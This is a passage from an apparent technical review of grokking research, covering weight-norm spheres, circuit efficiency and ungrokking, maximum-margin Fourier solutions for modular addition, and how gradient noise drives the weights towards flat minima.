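| MNIST, 1,000 images | enlarged | 0.0001 | 7 million to halve the norm | under 100,000 |
| QM9, 200 molecules | 3 | 0 | infinite | about 10,000 |
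| Modular addition | 1 | 1 | 700–1,200 | about 8,000 after memorising |

The formula is roughly right for the first two, but for MNIST it predicts generalisation far later than it happened. At the decay used for the published training curves, 100,000 steps of shrinking would reduce the weights by only 1%, so weight decay can hardly have caused the improvement. At stronger decays, between 0.1 and 1, the MNIST networks followed the inverse proportion. Liu and colleagues noticed that networks with very weak decay generalised sooner than expected, and again suggested implicit regularisation. One candidate is gradient noise, since they trained these networks on random batches of 200 images. Another is Adam, whose steps stay large when the gradients become small.

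For modular addition, the task that made grokking famous, the formula overestimates how fast the norm shrinks. Over 8,000 steps at the testbed's settings, weight decay alone would shrink the norm by a factor of about 3,000, but the norm shrinks far less in real networks. The training loss must therefore be counteracting most of the decay, which contradicts the derivation's main assumption that the training loss no longer matters after memorisation.

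### Representation as a second axis

Liu and colleagues had a separate explanation for grokking in arithmetic that allows for this resistance. The researchers attribute the fact that arithmetic networks grok from ordinary initial weights, while image networks don't, to the network's representation, which is how it encodes its inputs internally.

They studied ordinary addition in a simplified network. Each number i has an adjustable position E_i. A decoder, itself a small network, receives only the sum E_i + E_j and has to produce the answer. If the positions are evenly spaced in order along a line, 1 + 4 and 2 + 3 give the decoder the same input, so it needs to learn only one response per total. If the positions are random, every pair gives a different input, and the decoder must learn each one separately. With ten numbers there are 55 pairs, ignoring order, but only 19 totals.

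A decoder with a messy representation therefore has more to learn and needs larger weights, so w_c is larger than it is for an orderly representation. The standard norm suits the messy representation that the network starts with, but is too large for the orderly one it needs in order to generalise.

To map this, the team blended the two representations,

R = m R_random + (1 − m) R_linear,

where the "messiness" m runs from 0 for the orderly line to 1 for random positions. They then computed the reduced losses for each combination of m and w. At large norms the training loss was almost the same whatever the messiness, because a decoder with large weights can memorise anything. The test loss depended strongly on it.

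On this map, training first moves quickly to a point with a messy representation, a large norm and almost no training loss. Weight decay then lowers the logarithm of the norm at the constant speed ηγ, while the representation hardly changes because the training loss has almost no gradient there. Eventually the weights become too small to fit the data with such a messy representation, and the training loss begins to rise. Its gradient now opposes the shrinking and also pushes the representation towards the orderly line, where smaller weights can fit the data. The network moves slowly along this boundary, held against the slope by weight decay, until it reaches the generalising solution.

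The total time is

t = (L + h tan θ) / (ηγ),

where L is the overall fall in the logarithm of the norm, h is the overall fall in messiness, and θ now stands for the angle between the boundary and the norm axis. The first term, L/(ηγ), is the earlier formula. The second is the extra time that the network spends because it has to reorganise its representation as it shrinks. The total remains inversely proportional to weight decay but can be many times longer than free shrinking, as the modular-addition runs require. The agreement is only qualitative, because the angle and distances come from the simplified network and not from the transformer.

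The map also gives a reason why more data shortens the delay. With 55 training examples, the boundary led to the generalising solution at a shallow angle. With 45, the angle was steeper, which makes tan θ larger and the journey longer. With 25 or 35, the boundary didn't lead there at all, so the network would never generalise.

Liu and colleagues call the reasoning about this path a thought experiment. It assumes that the direction of the decoder's weights adjusts almost instantly, and that the representation moves in a straight line from its random start to the orderly arrangement. A real network's representation can change in many other ways. The thought experiment does explain how weight decay can help build structure even though it only pulls weights towards zero, which an account based on shrinking alone leaves out. Weight decay makes the weights too small for the messy arrangement to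 fit the training data well, and reducing the training loss then moves the representation towards a better one.

They also made an orderly version of MNIST by replacing each image with one whose pixels all equal its label, and blended these with the real images in the same way. Training and test losses were similar and hardly depended on the blend, so raw pixels were already a good enough representation. By their estimate, the representation makes the difference between 95% and 100% test accuracy on MNIST, but between guessing and perfect accuracy in arithmetic, which would explain why the delay is so much more dramatic in arithmetic. However, the comparison used all 60,000 images, and MNIST networks grokked only with far fewer. The representation might have mattered more with 1,000 images, so some of the contrast could come from the amount of data.

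### The Goldilocks zone

Liu and colleagues call the region around their sphere the Goldilocks zone and describe it as a shell in which generalisation is better than outside. They took the name from *The Goldilocks zone* (Fort and Scherlis, 2018), which instead identified its shell by the curvature of the loss.

They measured the Hessian at random, untrained points at various distances from the origin. Because the full matrix was too large, they restricted it to random low-dimensional planes. They recorded the fraction of its eigenvalues that were positive and the ratio Tr(H)/‖H‖, the sum of the eigenvalues divided by the square root of the sum of their squares. When this ratio is well above 1, the loss curves upwards in almost every randomly chosen direction. Both measures peaked within a thick, hollow shell, where the standard ways of choosing initial weights place a network.

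Part of the reason is geometric. The average loss of a random network is flat up to a certain weight norm and grows with the norm beyond it. A line tangent to a sphere centred on the origin moves away from the origin in both directions. If the loss grows outwards, it rises both ways along that line, so the point of contact looks like the bottom of a valley even if the loss is the same everywhere on the sphere.

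The curvature ratio did not correlate with accuracy, and Fort and Scherlis took it as a sign of a good place to start training rather than to finish. Two other results were closer to Liu and colleagues' idea. When Fort and Scherlis confined training to random low-dimensional spheres, networks reached good validation accuracy only if the radius was close to the standard one. When they trained all the weights from a smaller norm, the weights moved outwards into the zone. They therefore hypothesised that the zone contains many good final solutions as well as good starting points.

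This hypothesis resembles the claim in Omnigrok, but the evidence for it has little bearing on memorisation. A network confined to a few dimensions may do badly because it can't fit even the training data, whereas networks on the right-hand side of Omnigrok's U fit the training data perfectly and fail only on new examples.

Later work weakened the link between the zone and the norm. In *Deconstructing the Goldilocks Zone of Neural Network Initialization*, Vysogorets, Dawid and Kempe (2024) considered networks, such as ReLU networks without bias terms, in which multiplying every weight by α multiplies the outputs by α^L, where L is the number of layers. Dividing the outputs by α^L before converting them to probabilities restores the original predictions and curvature ratio, so a network of any norm can be in the zone. With a suitable learning rate, the rescaled network also follows the same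 training path as the original.

For the same reason, dividing the outputs of such a network by a constant would shift the L and the U of its reduced loss by the same amount along the norm axis, without changing their shapes. The value of w_c therefore depends on how the network scales its outputs as well as on the task.

Vysogorets and colleagues also found that the curvature zone poorly predicts which networks train well. A convolutional network on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, never did better than chance if its initial weights were more than 1.8 times the standard size, although the zone extended to 18 times the standard size. A fully connected network trained on pictures of clothing was closer to Omnigrok's prediction. With very large initial weights and no weight decay, it fitted the training data perfectly but levelled off at 75% test accuracy, ten percentage points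 below the same network with standard weights. The researchers attribute the lower accuracy to lazy training, in which a network fits its data while its internal features barely change.

Measurements on grokking networks show that the sphere has a fairly definite radius within a single setup, but the task alone does not determine it. *The Weight Norm Sets the Grokking Timescale*, which also clamps the norm to test its causal role, found that the norm at generalisation varied by only a few percent between comparable runs. But the norm was about 49 at a weight decay of 3, 55 at 1 and 63 at 0.3, and it increased with the modulus. If the landscape alone fixed the radius, changing the weight decay would affect how long the network took to generalise but not its norm when it did. *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking* (2026) found looser agreement, with 14.5% variation across five networks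 of equal width.

Some networks grok without moving inwards. In *When Data Falls Short* (2025), networks trained with Adam and no weight decay generalised late on modular addition and subtraction while their norm rose continuously. This conflicts with Omnigrok, which predicts that networks starting inside the sphere, and so moving outwards to reach it, generalise quickly. Networks can also move inwards without generalising. *Grokking Beyond the Euclidean Norm of Model Parameters* (2025) describes problems whose smallest-norm solution memorises the training data. On these problems, large initial weights shrink under weak weight decay, as Omnigrok describes, but the network doesn't learn the rule.

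## 2023: why generalising solutions might have smaller weights, and what the sphere means

Liu and colleagues measured how poorly networks generalise at large weight norms but mostly left unexplained why. In 2023, Varma and colleagues proposed that memorising more examples requires a larger weight norm, while a general rule needs the same norm however many examples there are. Weight decay would therefore favour the rule once the training set is large enough. From this they predicted two effects that, as far as they knew, nobody had reported.

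### The cost of memorising

A network gives each possible answer a score, called a logit, and outputs the answer with the highest logit. Varma and colleagues use "circuit" for any internal mechanism that turns inputs into logits, and call a circuit efficient if it produces large logits from a small weight norm.

Larger logits keep lowering the cross-entropy loss even after a network fits its training data, so the training loss pushes the weight norm up while weight decay pushes it down. If two circuits in the network both fit the training data, strengthening the more efficient one and weakening the other can keep the logits the same while lowering the norm.

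The rule should be the more efficient solution once the training set is large enough, because a circuit that implements it can handle a new example without changing, while a memorising circuit usually has to store something new. Suppose each stored example takes up one weight of size 1. Then 100 examples need a norm of 10, and 400 need a norm of 20. If the rule needs a norm of 15 however many examples there are, memorising needs the smaller norm below 225 examples, and the rule does above that. This crossing point is the critical dataset size. In real networks the stored examples share weights, so the norm may not grow as a square root, but the argument only requires that it grows.

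For generalisation to come late, the general circuit must be slower to learn as well as needing less norm than the memorising one. Otherwise, the network could learn it from the start. Varma and colleagues tested this in a simulation with two fixed lookup tables, one correct everywhere and the other correct only on the training examples. Gradient descent adjusted only how strongly each table contributed to the logits. When the memorising table needed twice as much norm for the same logits but had a head start, the test loss fell late. When the general table needed more norm, the test loss never fell, and when neither had a head start, there was no delay. According to their formula, the best strength for each table in this simulation is proportional to the inverse cube of the norm it needs for the same logits, so a table that needs half as much ends up eight times as strong.

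The simulation shows that these conditions are enough, but the team put them in by hand. They don't know why the rule is slower to learn in a real network. They think the enlarged initial weights in Omnigrok are one way to slow it down, and that something else slows it down in arithmetic tasks.

They also tracked the two circuits through an ordinary training run on modular addition. They split the logits into a part that fits the rule's trigonometric pattern and a remainder, which they attributed to memorising. Training accuracy was already perfect at step 200, when the weight norm peaked. By step 1,500 the norm had fallen and the rule contributed more to the correct logit than memorising did. Test loss began to fall at step 3,500, and the network generalised well by step 6,000. Splitting the logits this way tends to overstate the rule's share, so the rule may have overtaken memorising later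 than step 1,500.

### Ungrokking and semi-grokking

To measure the weight norm that each kind of circuit requires, Varma and colleagues needed networks with only one kind. They trained some on random answers, which a network can only memorise. They trained others on large parts of the table and kept those in which the trigonometric pattern made up more than 95% of the logits. To produce logits of a given size, the memorising networks needed a larger norm as the training set grew, while the networks that had learned the rule needed the same norm for every training set size. The norms varied a good deal between random seeds, and some memorising networks needed a smaller norm than the networks that had learned the rule.

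The theory also implies that grokking can be reversed. If a network that has learned the rule continues training on fewer examples than the critical size, memorising them takes smaller weights than applying the rule, and the network should lose the rule. The team call this ungrokking. It resembles catastrophic forgetting, in which a network loses an old skill while it learns a new one, except that here the network sees no new data, only fewer of the old examples.

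They trained networks on all 12,769 pairs and then continued training them on subsets of between 390 and 1,494 pairs. Training accuracy stayed perfect, but on the smallest subsets, accuracy on the remaining pairs fell almost to zero. Some runs on about 800–1,000 pairs ended near 70%. Accuracy fell at the same subset size whatever the strength of the weight decay. The theory predicts this too, because stronger decay penalises norm more in both circuits without changing which of them needs less norm. The team also saw ungrokking on many of nine further tasks, and the threshold didn't depend on the decay for most of these either.

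Near the critical dataset size, the two circuits need about equally large weights to produce the same outputs, and a network might end up with a mixture that generalises only partly. The theory allows this outcome, called semi-grokking, but doesn't require it. In 200 runs on 1,500 to 2,050 pairs, at least six ended in semi-grokking, and the main example levelled off at 83% test accuracy. Many other runs stayed at middling accuracy for millions of steps before generalising fully. Six runs on a single task are much weaker evidence than the ungrokking results.

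The critical size also depended on where training started. Networks that started from random weights needed about 2,000 pairs to reach 70% accuracy, at least twice as many as networks that had already learned the rule. Varma and colleagues conclude that a single critical size is "an oversimplified concept". In the ungrokking experiments, networks that started with the rule always ended with a lower training loss than those that started from random weights. A randomly started network can therefore stay in a memorising solution even when a better one exists, so ungrokking is the better guide to the dataset size at which memorising and generalising need equally large weights.

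Experiments with other moduli fit the theory less well. Nanda and colleagues suggest that their networks needed stronger decay at modulus 53 because the 840 or so training pairs are so easy to memorise. Under the efficiency theory, the strength of the decay shouldn't matter in this way, though the weaker decay may have acted too slowly for the networks to generalise before the run ended. At modulus 401, their networks generalised immediately when trained on 20% of the pairs but never when trained on 10%, or about 16,000 examples, even though 3,830 were enough at modulus 113. A larger modulus must therefore make the rule require larger weights, or at least make it harder to find.

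Ungrokking is hard to explain as an undirected random walk. A network that has learned the rule still answers every remaining example correctly after some are removed from the training set, so it stays in the zero-loss set. A random walk could then take it to a memorising solution, because a smaller training set allows more of them. But the same walk would have to leave the network at the rule when the training set is slightly larger, and on Millidge's assumption memorising solutions fill most of the zero-loss set there too. These experiments also used the full batch, so they had no sampling noise to drive a walk. A difference in weight norm between the two kinds of solution pushes the weights towards the rule on large training sets and away from it on small ones.

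The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* still credits the theory with predicting both effects before anyone had seen them. The theory's main gap is that it doesn't explain grokking without weight decay. Varma and colleagues speculate that gradient descent has a regularising effect of its own, and that the speed of the transition depends on the sum of this effect and weight decay. That would explain why grokking slows, but doesn't always disappear, as weight decay goes to zero. They also model weight decay as a penalty added to the loss, but trained their networks with AdamW, which applies the decay separately. The balance in their equations therefore only approximates the one in their experiments.

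### The rule for modular addition

The generalising solution to modular addition is known in enough detail to see why it might be cheap. On the circle for frequency k, the number a sits at the angle 2πka/113. After adding the angles for a and b, the network gives each possible answer c the score

cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113).

The score is 1 for the correct answer and lower for every other answer. One frequency is not enough in practice, because some wrong answers score almost as high. At frequency 14, an answer that is 8 too large scores 0.998, since 14 × 8 = 112 and a full turn is 113. The main network of Nanda and colleagues uses five frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If all five count equally, the correct answer scores 5 and the answer that is 8 too large scores 1.4.

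To answer 12,769 questions, this network relies almost entirely on ten directions in its hidden layer, a sine and a cosine for each of five frequencies. When Nanda and colleagues kept only those directions, the loss halved, and when they removed them, the network did worse than uniform guessing. Of the 512 hidden units, 433 mostly follow a single frequency.

*Flat Loss, Evolving Features* (2026) measures this kind of structure without choosing frequencies in advance. Its "Fourier fraction" is the share of the hidden units' variation over the whole table that depends only on the sum a + b. Random values would give about 0.9% at modulus 113. Strongly active units count for more, so the fraction can rise when the relevant units grow, even if the network learns no new features.

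A network can implement the rule with many different sets of frequencies. Nanda and colleagues' other four runs with the same settings each used three or four frequencies, with a different selection every time. The 56 distinct frequencies allow about 3.8 million sets of five. Varma and colleagues suspect that some sets are more efficient than others, which could explain part of the variation between seeds.

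Each version also has an enormous number of exact copies. Swapping two hidden units, along with all their incoming and outgoing weights, doesn't change what the network computes. It also leaves the norm unchanged, because it only reorders the weights. With 512 units there are 512! orderings, or about 10¹¹⁶⁶, so a generalising solution usually has that many copies on the same sphere around the origin. Memorising solutions have just as many copies on spheres of their own, so the symmetry gives no reason to expect generalising solutions at any particular radius.

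Weight decay may also influence which version of the rule a network learns. When Nanda and colleagues trained networks with weight decay, every one that generalised had learned some form of the trigonometric method. But in networks trained with dropout, the weights that encode the numbers were not concentrated on a few frequencies. The researchers suspect that these networks needed longer training, and that dropout forces a network to keep spare copies of what it has learned.

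### Maximum-margin solutions

Morwani, Edelman and colleagues (2023) proved in *Feature emergence via margin maximization* that the trigonometric method is the most efficient one possible for a simplified network. A network's margin on one example is the correct answer's logit minus the highest wrong logit, and its margin on a dataset is the smallest of these gaps. To compare networks fairly, they first scale the weights to norm 1, which gives the normalised margin. The solution with the largest normalised margin also needs the smallest weight norm to reach a given margin on the dataset. This measure is close to efficiency as Varma's team define it, but it depends only on the example with the smallest gap.

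Their network has one hidden layer and squares the input to each hidden unit. For the pair (a, b), a unit contributes

(u_a + v_b)² w,

where u_a and v_b are its input weights for the two numbers, and the vector w holds its output weights, one for each possible answer. Doubling every weight multiplies the outputs by eight. For an odd prime modulus p and at least 4(p − 1) hidden units, the largest normalised margin on the complete addition table is

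γ* = √(2/27) / (√p (p − 1)).

In any network that reaches this margin, the weights of each hidden unit follow cosine waves of a single frequency, and the network as a whole uses every frequency from 1 to (p − 1)/2.

Each unit uses a single frequency because it then contributes more to the margin for the same weight norm. Averaged over the table, a unit's contribution is a sum over frequencies, and each term multiplies the amounts of that frequency in u, v and w. If the unit splits its weight norm evenly between two frequencies, all three amounts shrink by a factor of √2 at each frequency, so each product shrinks by a factor of 2√2. The two products together then reach only 71% of what one frequency would give.

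Using every frequency helps because the margin depends on the highest-scoring wrong answer. With all 56 frequencies at modulus 113, the cosines sum to 56 for the correct answer and to −½ for every wrong one. With five frequencies, some wrong answers score well above others.

The formula for γ* also implies that this network needs a norm of at least (g/γ*)^(1/3) to implement the rule with a gap of g. This minimum grows roughly as √p, so it is about 1.9 times as large for modulus 401 as for modulus 113. That fits the finding that larger moduli need more examples, although nobody has a matching formula for the norm needed to memorise them. The norm in the theorem differs slightly from the usual one because it adds the cubes of the lengths of the hidden units' weight vectors instead of their squares.

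The theorem covers the complete table, so there are no held-out examples to separate memorising from generalising in the usual way. Morwani and colleagues construct weights that fit the whole table without being concentrated on single frequencies, and these have a smaller margin. The trigonometric method therefore has a larger margin than other ways of getting the whole table right, but this doesn't give the critical dataset size when the network sees only part of the table.

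In the experiments, a network with squared activations, trained with a small penalty on the matching norm, came close to the predicted margin and used all the frequencies. A ReLU network trained with an ordinary weight penalty matched the theory less closely, with about 90% of a typical unit's strength at one frequency. The testbed transformers, which use three to five frequencies, differ more from the theory. Their architecture may give them a different optimum, or training may have stopped at a good solution that isn't the best.

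*Fourier Circuits in Neural Networks and Transformers* (2024) extends the theorem to sums of k numbers. Its proof requires four times as many hidden units for each added number, reaching 2,944 for four numbers at modulus 47. Both theorems describe the best end point but not how training gets there. *Alternating Gradient Flows* (2025) models that process for a similar network, in which the frequencies appear one at a time as training moves from one saddle point to the next.

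### Why should the norm matter at all?

Hu raises an objection to the Goldilocks zone in the lecture slides *Toward Demystifying Grokking*. Many networks, including the ReLU networks that Vysogorets and colleagues considered, are homogeneous, meaning that multiplying all the weights by c multiplies the outputs by c^L and leaves the predicted answers unchanged. Accuracy therefore depends only on the direction of the weights from the origin.

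A generalising solution of such a network therefore lies on a ray that starts near the origin and crosses every sphere. Every point on the ray has the same test accuracy. The same is true of every memorising solution. If "generalising" refers to accuracy, generalising solutions can't lie mostly near one sphere, because the same fraction of directions generalises at every radius.

The testbed transformer's final step multiplies the hidden values by a matrix, so scaling up that matrix alone scales up all the logits. Each generalising solution therefore has copies with identical predictions at every larger norm. This is true even though the transformer is not exactly homogeneous, since it has some bias terms and its attention patterns change when the weights grow.

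Training doesn't treat all points on a ray equally, which answers the objection. With a squared-error loss, the outputs must match fixed target numbers, so only one point on the ray can fit exactly. With cross-entropy, the training loss alone would favour ever larger weights, but weight decay adds a penalty proportional to the square of the norm, so the total loss is lowest at a finite norm. Hu cites a proof that, as the decay becomes very weak, the solution with the lowest total loss is the maximum-margin one. Researchers later studied whether and when gradient descent reaches it.

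Together with circuit efficiency, this gives the sphere a different meaning. If a solution has normalised margin γ, its gap at norm r is γr^L. To fit the training data with a gap of at least G, it needs

r ≥ (G/γ)^(1/L).

Memorising solutions can therefore fit the data this well only outside a certain radius, and the rule can do so only outside a smaller one. With L = 3, a rule with eight times the normalised margin needs half the radius. In the shell between the two radii, only the rule fits this well. Further out, both do, and training usually finds a memorising solution first because it is quicker to learn. Once weight decay shrinks the weights enough to bring the network into the shell, a memorising solution can no longer fit the data this well.

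This would produce Omnigrok's L-shaped training curve and U-shaped test curve even if good directions were not concentrated near a sphere. It also connects the sphere to ungrokking. With fewer training examples, memorising solutions have larger margins, so their radius shrinks. At the critical dataset size it equals the radius of the generalising solutions, and below that size the solutions with the smallest norms are memorising ones. Real networks mix the two kinds of circuit and are rarely exactly homogeneous, so the boundaries should be blurred.

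### Shells that form by chance

In a space with hundreds of thousands of dimensions, points can gather near a sphere for reasons unrelated to generalisation. The following calculation, which is not taken from any of the papers, leaves out the training data and shows only where random weights end up.

The volume of a ball of radius r in d dimensions is proportional to r^d. For the testbed transformer, d is about 227,000, so increasing the radius by 1% multiplies the volume by 1.01^227,000, or about 10⁹⁸¹. Half of the ball's volume lies in the outermost 0.0003% of its radius. A random walk that spreads evenly through this space therefore moves outwards. Almost every random step is nearly perpendicular to the line from the origin, and by Pythagoras's theorem a perpendicular step always increases the distance from the origin.

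Weight decay can stop this. Suppose that random steps and weight decay together give each weight a Gaussian distribution with standard deviation s, as in Millidge's sampling picture. The probability of finding the weights at distance r is then proportional to

r^(d−1) exp(−r²/2s²).

This peaks at almost exactly s√d, the radius of the thin shell in that picture, with a spread of about s/√2. With s = 0.05, the radius is 23.8 and the spread is 0.035, or 0.15% of the radius. The shell is thin because the squared norm is a sum of 227,000 independent terms whose fluctuations mostly cancel.

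The calculation does not depend on the task, so the shell appears whether the networks on it generalise, memorise or guess. For example, freshly initialised networks of the same design have almost identical norms because their weights are independent random draws, even though none of them has learned anything. Similar norms among trained networks are therefore weak evidence for a sphere of generalising solutions, unless memorising networks have clearly different norms under the same conditions.

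The calculation also makes it hard to believe that a random walk finds generalising solutions closer to the origin. With s = 0.05, the weights are about 10²⁷⁰⁰ times less likely to be at radius 20 than at radius 23.8. To reach radius 20, they would need an inward pull stronger than the outward push from the noise.

The chance explanation also gets the effect of weight decay wrong. If the noise stays the same, s is proportional to one over the square root of the decay, so increasing the decay tenfold should shrink the shell by a factor of about 3.2. In *The Weight Norm Sets the Grokking Timescale*, the same increase lowered the norm at generalisation by a factor of only 1.3. A balance between the training loss and weight decay fits that small change better. The cross-entropy loss falls exponentially as the gap between the scores for right and wrong answers grows, so even a large change in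 the decay moves the balance only a little.

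## 2023: can gradient noise drive the drift?

In his September 2023 addendum, Millidge gave two reasons why a random walk among zero-loss solutions should reach solutions that generalise and stay there. Both depend on the assumption that flatter solutions generalise better. One is that gradient noise pushes the weights towards flatter parts of the zero-loss set. The other is that flat regions have more volume, so even an undirected walk would spend most of its time in them.

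The first reason rests on theory published between 2019 and 2021. That theory's strongest results are about noise in the training labels, and the standard grokking experiments have no label noise.

### How noise turns into a drift

Gradient noise can move the weights towards flatter solutions, even though the noise averages to zero and the gradient is zero at a zero-loss solution. The zero-loss set is like the floor of a valley whose walls are steeper in some places than in others. Noise repeatedly pushes the weights a short way up the walls, and the same push raises the loss more where the walls are steeper. Gradient descent then moves the weights mostly back to the floor, but also slightly along the valley towards its flatter parts. These small movements along the valley add up, while displacements up opposite walls cancel.

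The average squared displacement is proportional to the learning rate η, and each step multiplies the gradient by η again, so the drift per step is proportional to η². The weights need roughly 1/η steps to reach the valley floor and 1/η² steps to travel a fixed distance along it. At η = 0.01, ignoring constants, that is about 100 steps to reach the floor and 10,000 to travel along it. Grokking follows the same pattern of a quick fit and then a long, slow change.

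Blanc, Gupta and colleagues (2019), in *Implicit regularization for deep neural networks driven by an Ornstein-Uhlenbeck like process*, analysed training in which every step adds a fresh random error to the label. They showed that, with a squared-error loss, a zero-loss solution attracts the weights only if no nearby zero-loss solution has a lower penalty, where the penalty measures how sensitive the network's outputs on the training examples are to its weights. Among zero-loss solutions, this penalty is proportional to the trace of the Hessian (the sum of its eigenvalues), so the solutions that attract the weights are the locally flattest ones.

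One of their experiments looks very much like grokking. The task was to recover a 100 × 100 matrix with a simple hidden structure from 2,500 measurements. Training error quickly fell to zero with or without label noise. Test error levelled off at a high value without the noise, but with label noise it also fell to zero, though much later, after a time inversely proportional to the square of the learning rate.

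### What the theorems cover

The 2019 proof describes only a short stretch of the journey. It follows the weights for about η^(−1.6) steps, in which they move a distance of about η^0.4, and this shrinks to nothing as the learning rate does. Damian, Ma and Lee (2021), in *Label Noise SGD Provably Prefers Flat Global Minimizers*, extended the result by repeating the local argument from one reference point to the next. They proved that SGD with label noise behaves as if it were minimising

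L + (ησ²/B) R,

where L is the training loss, σ is the size of the label noise and B is the batch size. For small learning rates, R is a quarter of the Hessian trace. At larger ones, it penalises the largest eigenvalues more heavily. Training that starts near a zero-loss solution comes close to a stationary point of this combined loss, meaning a point where its gradient is nearly zero. The theorem doesn't guarantee that this is the flattest solution available.

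*What Happens after SGD Reaches Zero Loss?* (Li, Wang and Arora, 2021) described the whole path over about 1/η² steps, in the limit of a very small learning rate η. The result allows any kind of noise. Noise along the zero-loss set remains a random walk, while noise across it becomes a drift. Label noise acts only across the set, so in the limit the weights move smoothly, without randomness, towards a smaller Hessian trace. Noise of equal strength in every direction gives a random walk with a pull towards flatter regions, which is closer to what Millidge had in mind.

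Li and colleagues also proved that this drift can improve generalisation. The task is to learn a linear rule in which only κ of d inputs matter, and the model writes each coefficient as u² − v². From almost any starting point, SGD with label noise needs a number of examples proportional to κ ln d, while gradient descent in the lazy regime needs a number proportional to d. With a million inputs of which ten matter, κ ln d is about 140, so SGD with label noise can need far fewer examples. The proof is for SGD, and they left Adam to future work.

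Damian and colleagues tested the effect on an image network without weight decay. They started from two solutions that fitted all the CIFAR-10 training images but had test accuracies of 76% and 48%. The worse solution came from training the network first on random labels and then on the true labels. They then continued training from each solution while flipping a fifth of the labels at random. From the better start, the network reached the test accuracy of an ordinary SGD run, and from the worse start it came within one percentage point of that accuracy. The Hessian trace fell as test accuracy rose.

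However, flipping labels changes the objective as well as adding noise. In a two-class problem with a fifth of the labels flipped, the average loss is lowest when the network gives the correct answer a probability of 80%, so ever larger outputs no longer reduce the loss. Part of the improvement could come from this limit on confidence.

### A worked example

The two-weight model w₁w₂x shows how the noise-driven drift compares with weight decay. The numbers here come from direct calculation and not from the papers. Call the weights u and v, and train on x = 1 with target 1 and loss ½(uv − 1)². The zero-loss set is the curve uv = 1, where the Hessian trace is u² + v². (This is half the curvature given earlier, because of the factor ½ in the loss.)

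Now add a random error of +0.1 or −0.1 to the target at each step. If r is the output minus the noisy target, the update is

u ← u − ηrv,  v ← v − ηru.

Squaring both new weights and subtracting gives

u² − v² ← (1 − η²r²)(u² − v²).

The terms proportional to η appear in both squares and cancel, so the equation is exact. The imbalance between the weights shrinks for either sign of r, as long as the step is not too large. On the curve, a smaller imbalance means a flatter solution, and the flattest points are (1, 1) and (−1, −1).

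With η = 0.01 and r close to ±0.1, label noise removes about one millionth of the imbalance per step, so the imbalance takes about 1,000,000 steps to fall to 37% of its starting value. Weight decay of strength λ multiplies the imbalance by about 1 − 2ηλ per step, so at λ = 0.01 the same fall takes about 5,000 steps. Going from (4, ¼) to roughly (1.1, 0.91) takes about 3.6 million steps with label noise alone and about 19,000 with weight decay alone.

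Gradient noise and weight decay lead to almost the same place, because the flattest point on this curve also has the smallest weight norm. Weight decay stops slightly short of the curve, at a product of about 0.99, but nobody could tell from the final weights which force had brought them there. The two are easier to distinguish by how the learning rate affects their speed, since halving it makes the noise-driven drift four times slower and the decay-driven drift only twice as slow.

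In this model, label noise acts like weight decay with a strength of ησ²/2, or 0.00005 in the example. Flatness and small weights also overlap in the published examples. In the matrix task of Blanc and colleagues, the penalty is on average proportional to the squared weight norm. In the sparse task of Li and colleagues, the penalty is exactly four times the squared norm if every input is +1 or −1. Some of the clearest evidence that noise leads to flat solutions is therefore also evidence that it leads to small-weight solutions.

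### Do flat regions hold more volume?

Millidge's second reason requires only a walk that spreads evenly over all weights that nearly fit the data, even without a drift. A flat stretch of valley is wider than a steep one, and the difference multiplies with each added dimension. If a region has 10% less curvature than another in each of 1,000 directions, its cross-section has about 8 × 10²² times the volume. Millidge expected this to make grokking easier and more predictable in larger networks, if the walk had time to explore.

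The argument can also fail because of the valley's length, as the curve uv = 1 shows. The weights whose product is within 0.01 of 1 form a strip that narrows as u grows, but its area between u = 4 and u = 16 is the same as between u = 1 and u = 4, and its area further out is infinite. A walk that spread evenly over the strip would end up far from the flattest point unless weight decay held it back, and the result would then depend on weight decay as well as flatness.

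Minibatch noise may not favour the widest region either. *A Bootstrap Perspective on Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2025) compares SGD, gradient descent, and gradient descent with added Gaussian noise on a two-dimensional loss. The loss has a good minimum and a deeper, broader, misleading one that exists only because of the particular training sample. SGD still ended in the good minimum, where the gradients of different examples agreed more closely, and had a lower average test loss than the other two methods. The effect depended on the noise coming from the data.

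Song and Ye (2026), in *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, trained transformers of many widths on modular division, with ten seeds for each width. The smaller networks that learned the task generalised without delay, even when they were large enough to store the training set. For most moduli, a consistent delay appeared only in larger networks, starting at roughly the size where fitting an equally large set of random labels became as fast as learning the rule. Larger networks also learned the rule faster, as Millidge expected, but their memorising sped up even more. This result is easier to explain as a race between memorising and learning the rule than as a search through a growing volume.

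### When the noise disappears

In the worked example, the drift stops when r reaches zero, because the factor 1 − η²r² is then 1. With clean labels, r is the model's error, which training soon removes. Starting from (4, ½), the model fits its example within a few dozen steps, and the imbalance shrinks by about 0.03% in total, however long training continues.

The same thing happens in larger networks trained with a squared-error loss. Each example's gradient is its error multiplied by the gradient of the network's output. If every error is zero, every batch's gradient is zero, and random sampling produces no noise. As Damian and colleagues point out, minibatch SGD stays at such a solution, even one that generalises badly. Millidge's walk would therefore end at the first exact solution it reached.

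Blanc and colleagues suggested that hard-to-fit data might have the same effect as label noise. Adding random errors to a label is equivalent to training on two copies of each example with slightly different answers, and no network can fit both. The arithmetic tables contain no such conflicting examples.

With cross-entropy, the errors never reach zero, but they shrink as the network becomes more confident. When it gives the right answer a probability of 99.9%, the error is 0.001, and a drift proportional to the squared error is a million times weaker than at an error of 1. Noise could be more important earlier in training. *Noise-Driven Exploration and Transient Freezing Select Flat Minima in Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2026) finds that stronger noise makes SGD settle in one valley later, which gives it more time to find a flatter one. But a network about to grok has already fitted its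 data, so its noise is usually weak by then.

Weight decay can sustain gradient noise by preventing the network from becoming too confident. In *Why Do We Need Weight Decay in Modern Deep Learning?* (2024), D'Angelo, Andriushchenko and colleagues conjectured that weight decay helps image networks because it keeps the cross-entropy loss above zero, and the remaining noise then pushes training towards solutions whose outputs are less sensitive to the weights, even without errors added to the labels. In their experiments, runs with different initial learning rates ended with the same weight norm and training loss but different test errors, so the final norm did not determine how well those networks generalised. This result is weaker evidence about grokking, because the networks contained normalisation layers, which cancel the scale of many of the weights.

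Noise and weight decay can also jointly affect the timing. In *Fast Mixing of Stochastic Gradient Descent with Normalization and Weight Decay*, Li, Wang and Yu studied losses that depend only on the direction of the weights. They proved that SGD with weight decay settles into a stable distribution of directions in about 1/(ηλ) steps, up to logarithmic factors, if the noise acts in every direction along the set of solutions. Without weight decay, SGD explores in the same way but exponentially more slowly, because noise makes the weights grow, so each step changes their direction less. By their formula, if ηλ = 0.001, 2,000 steps with decay are equivalent to about 745,000 without it.

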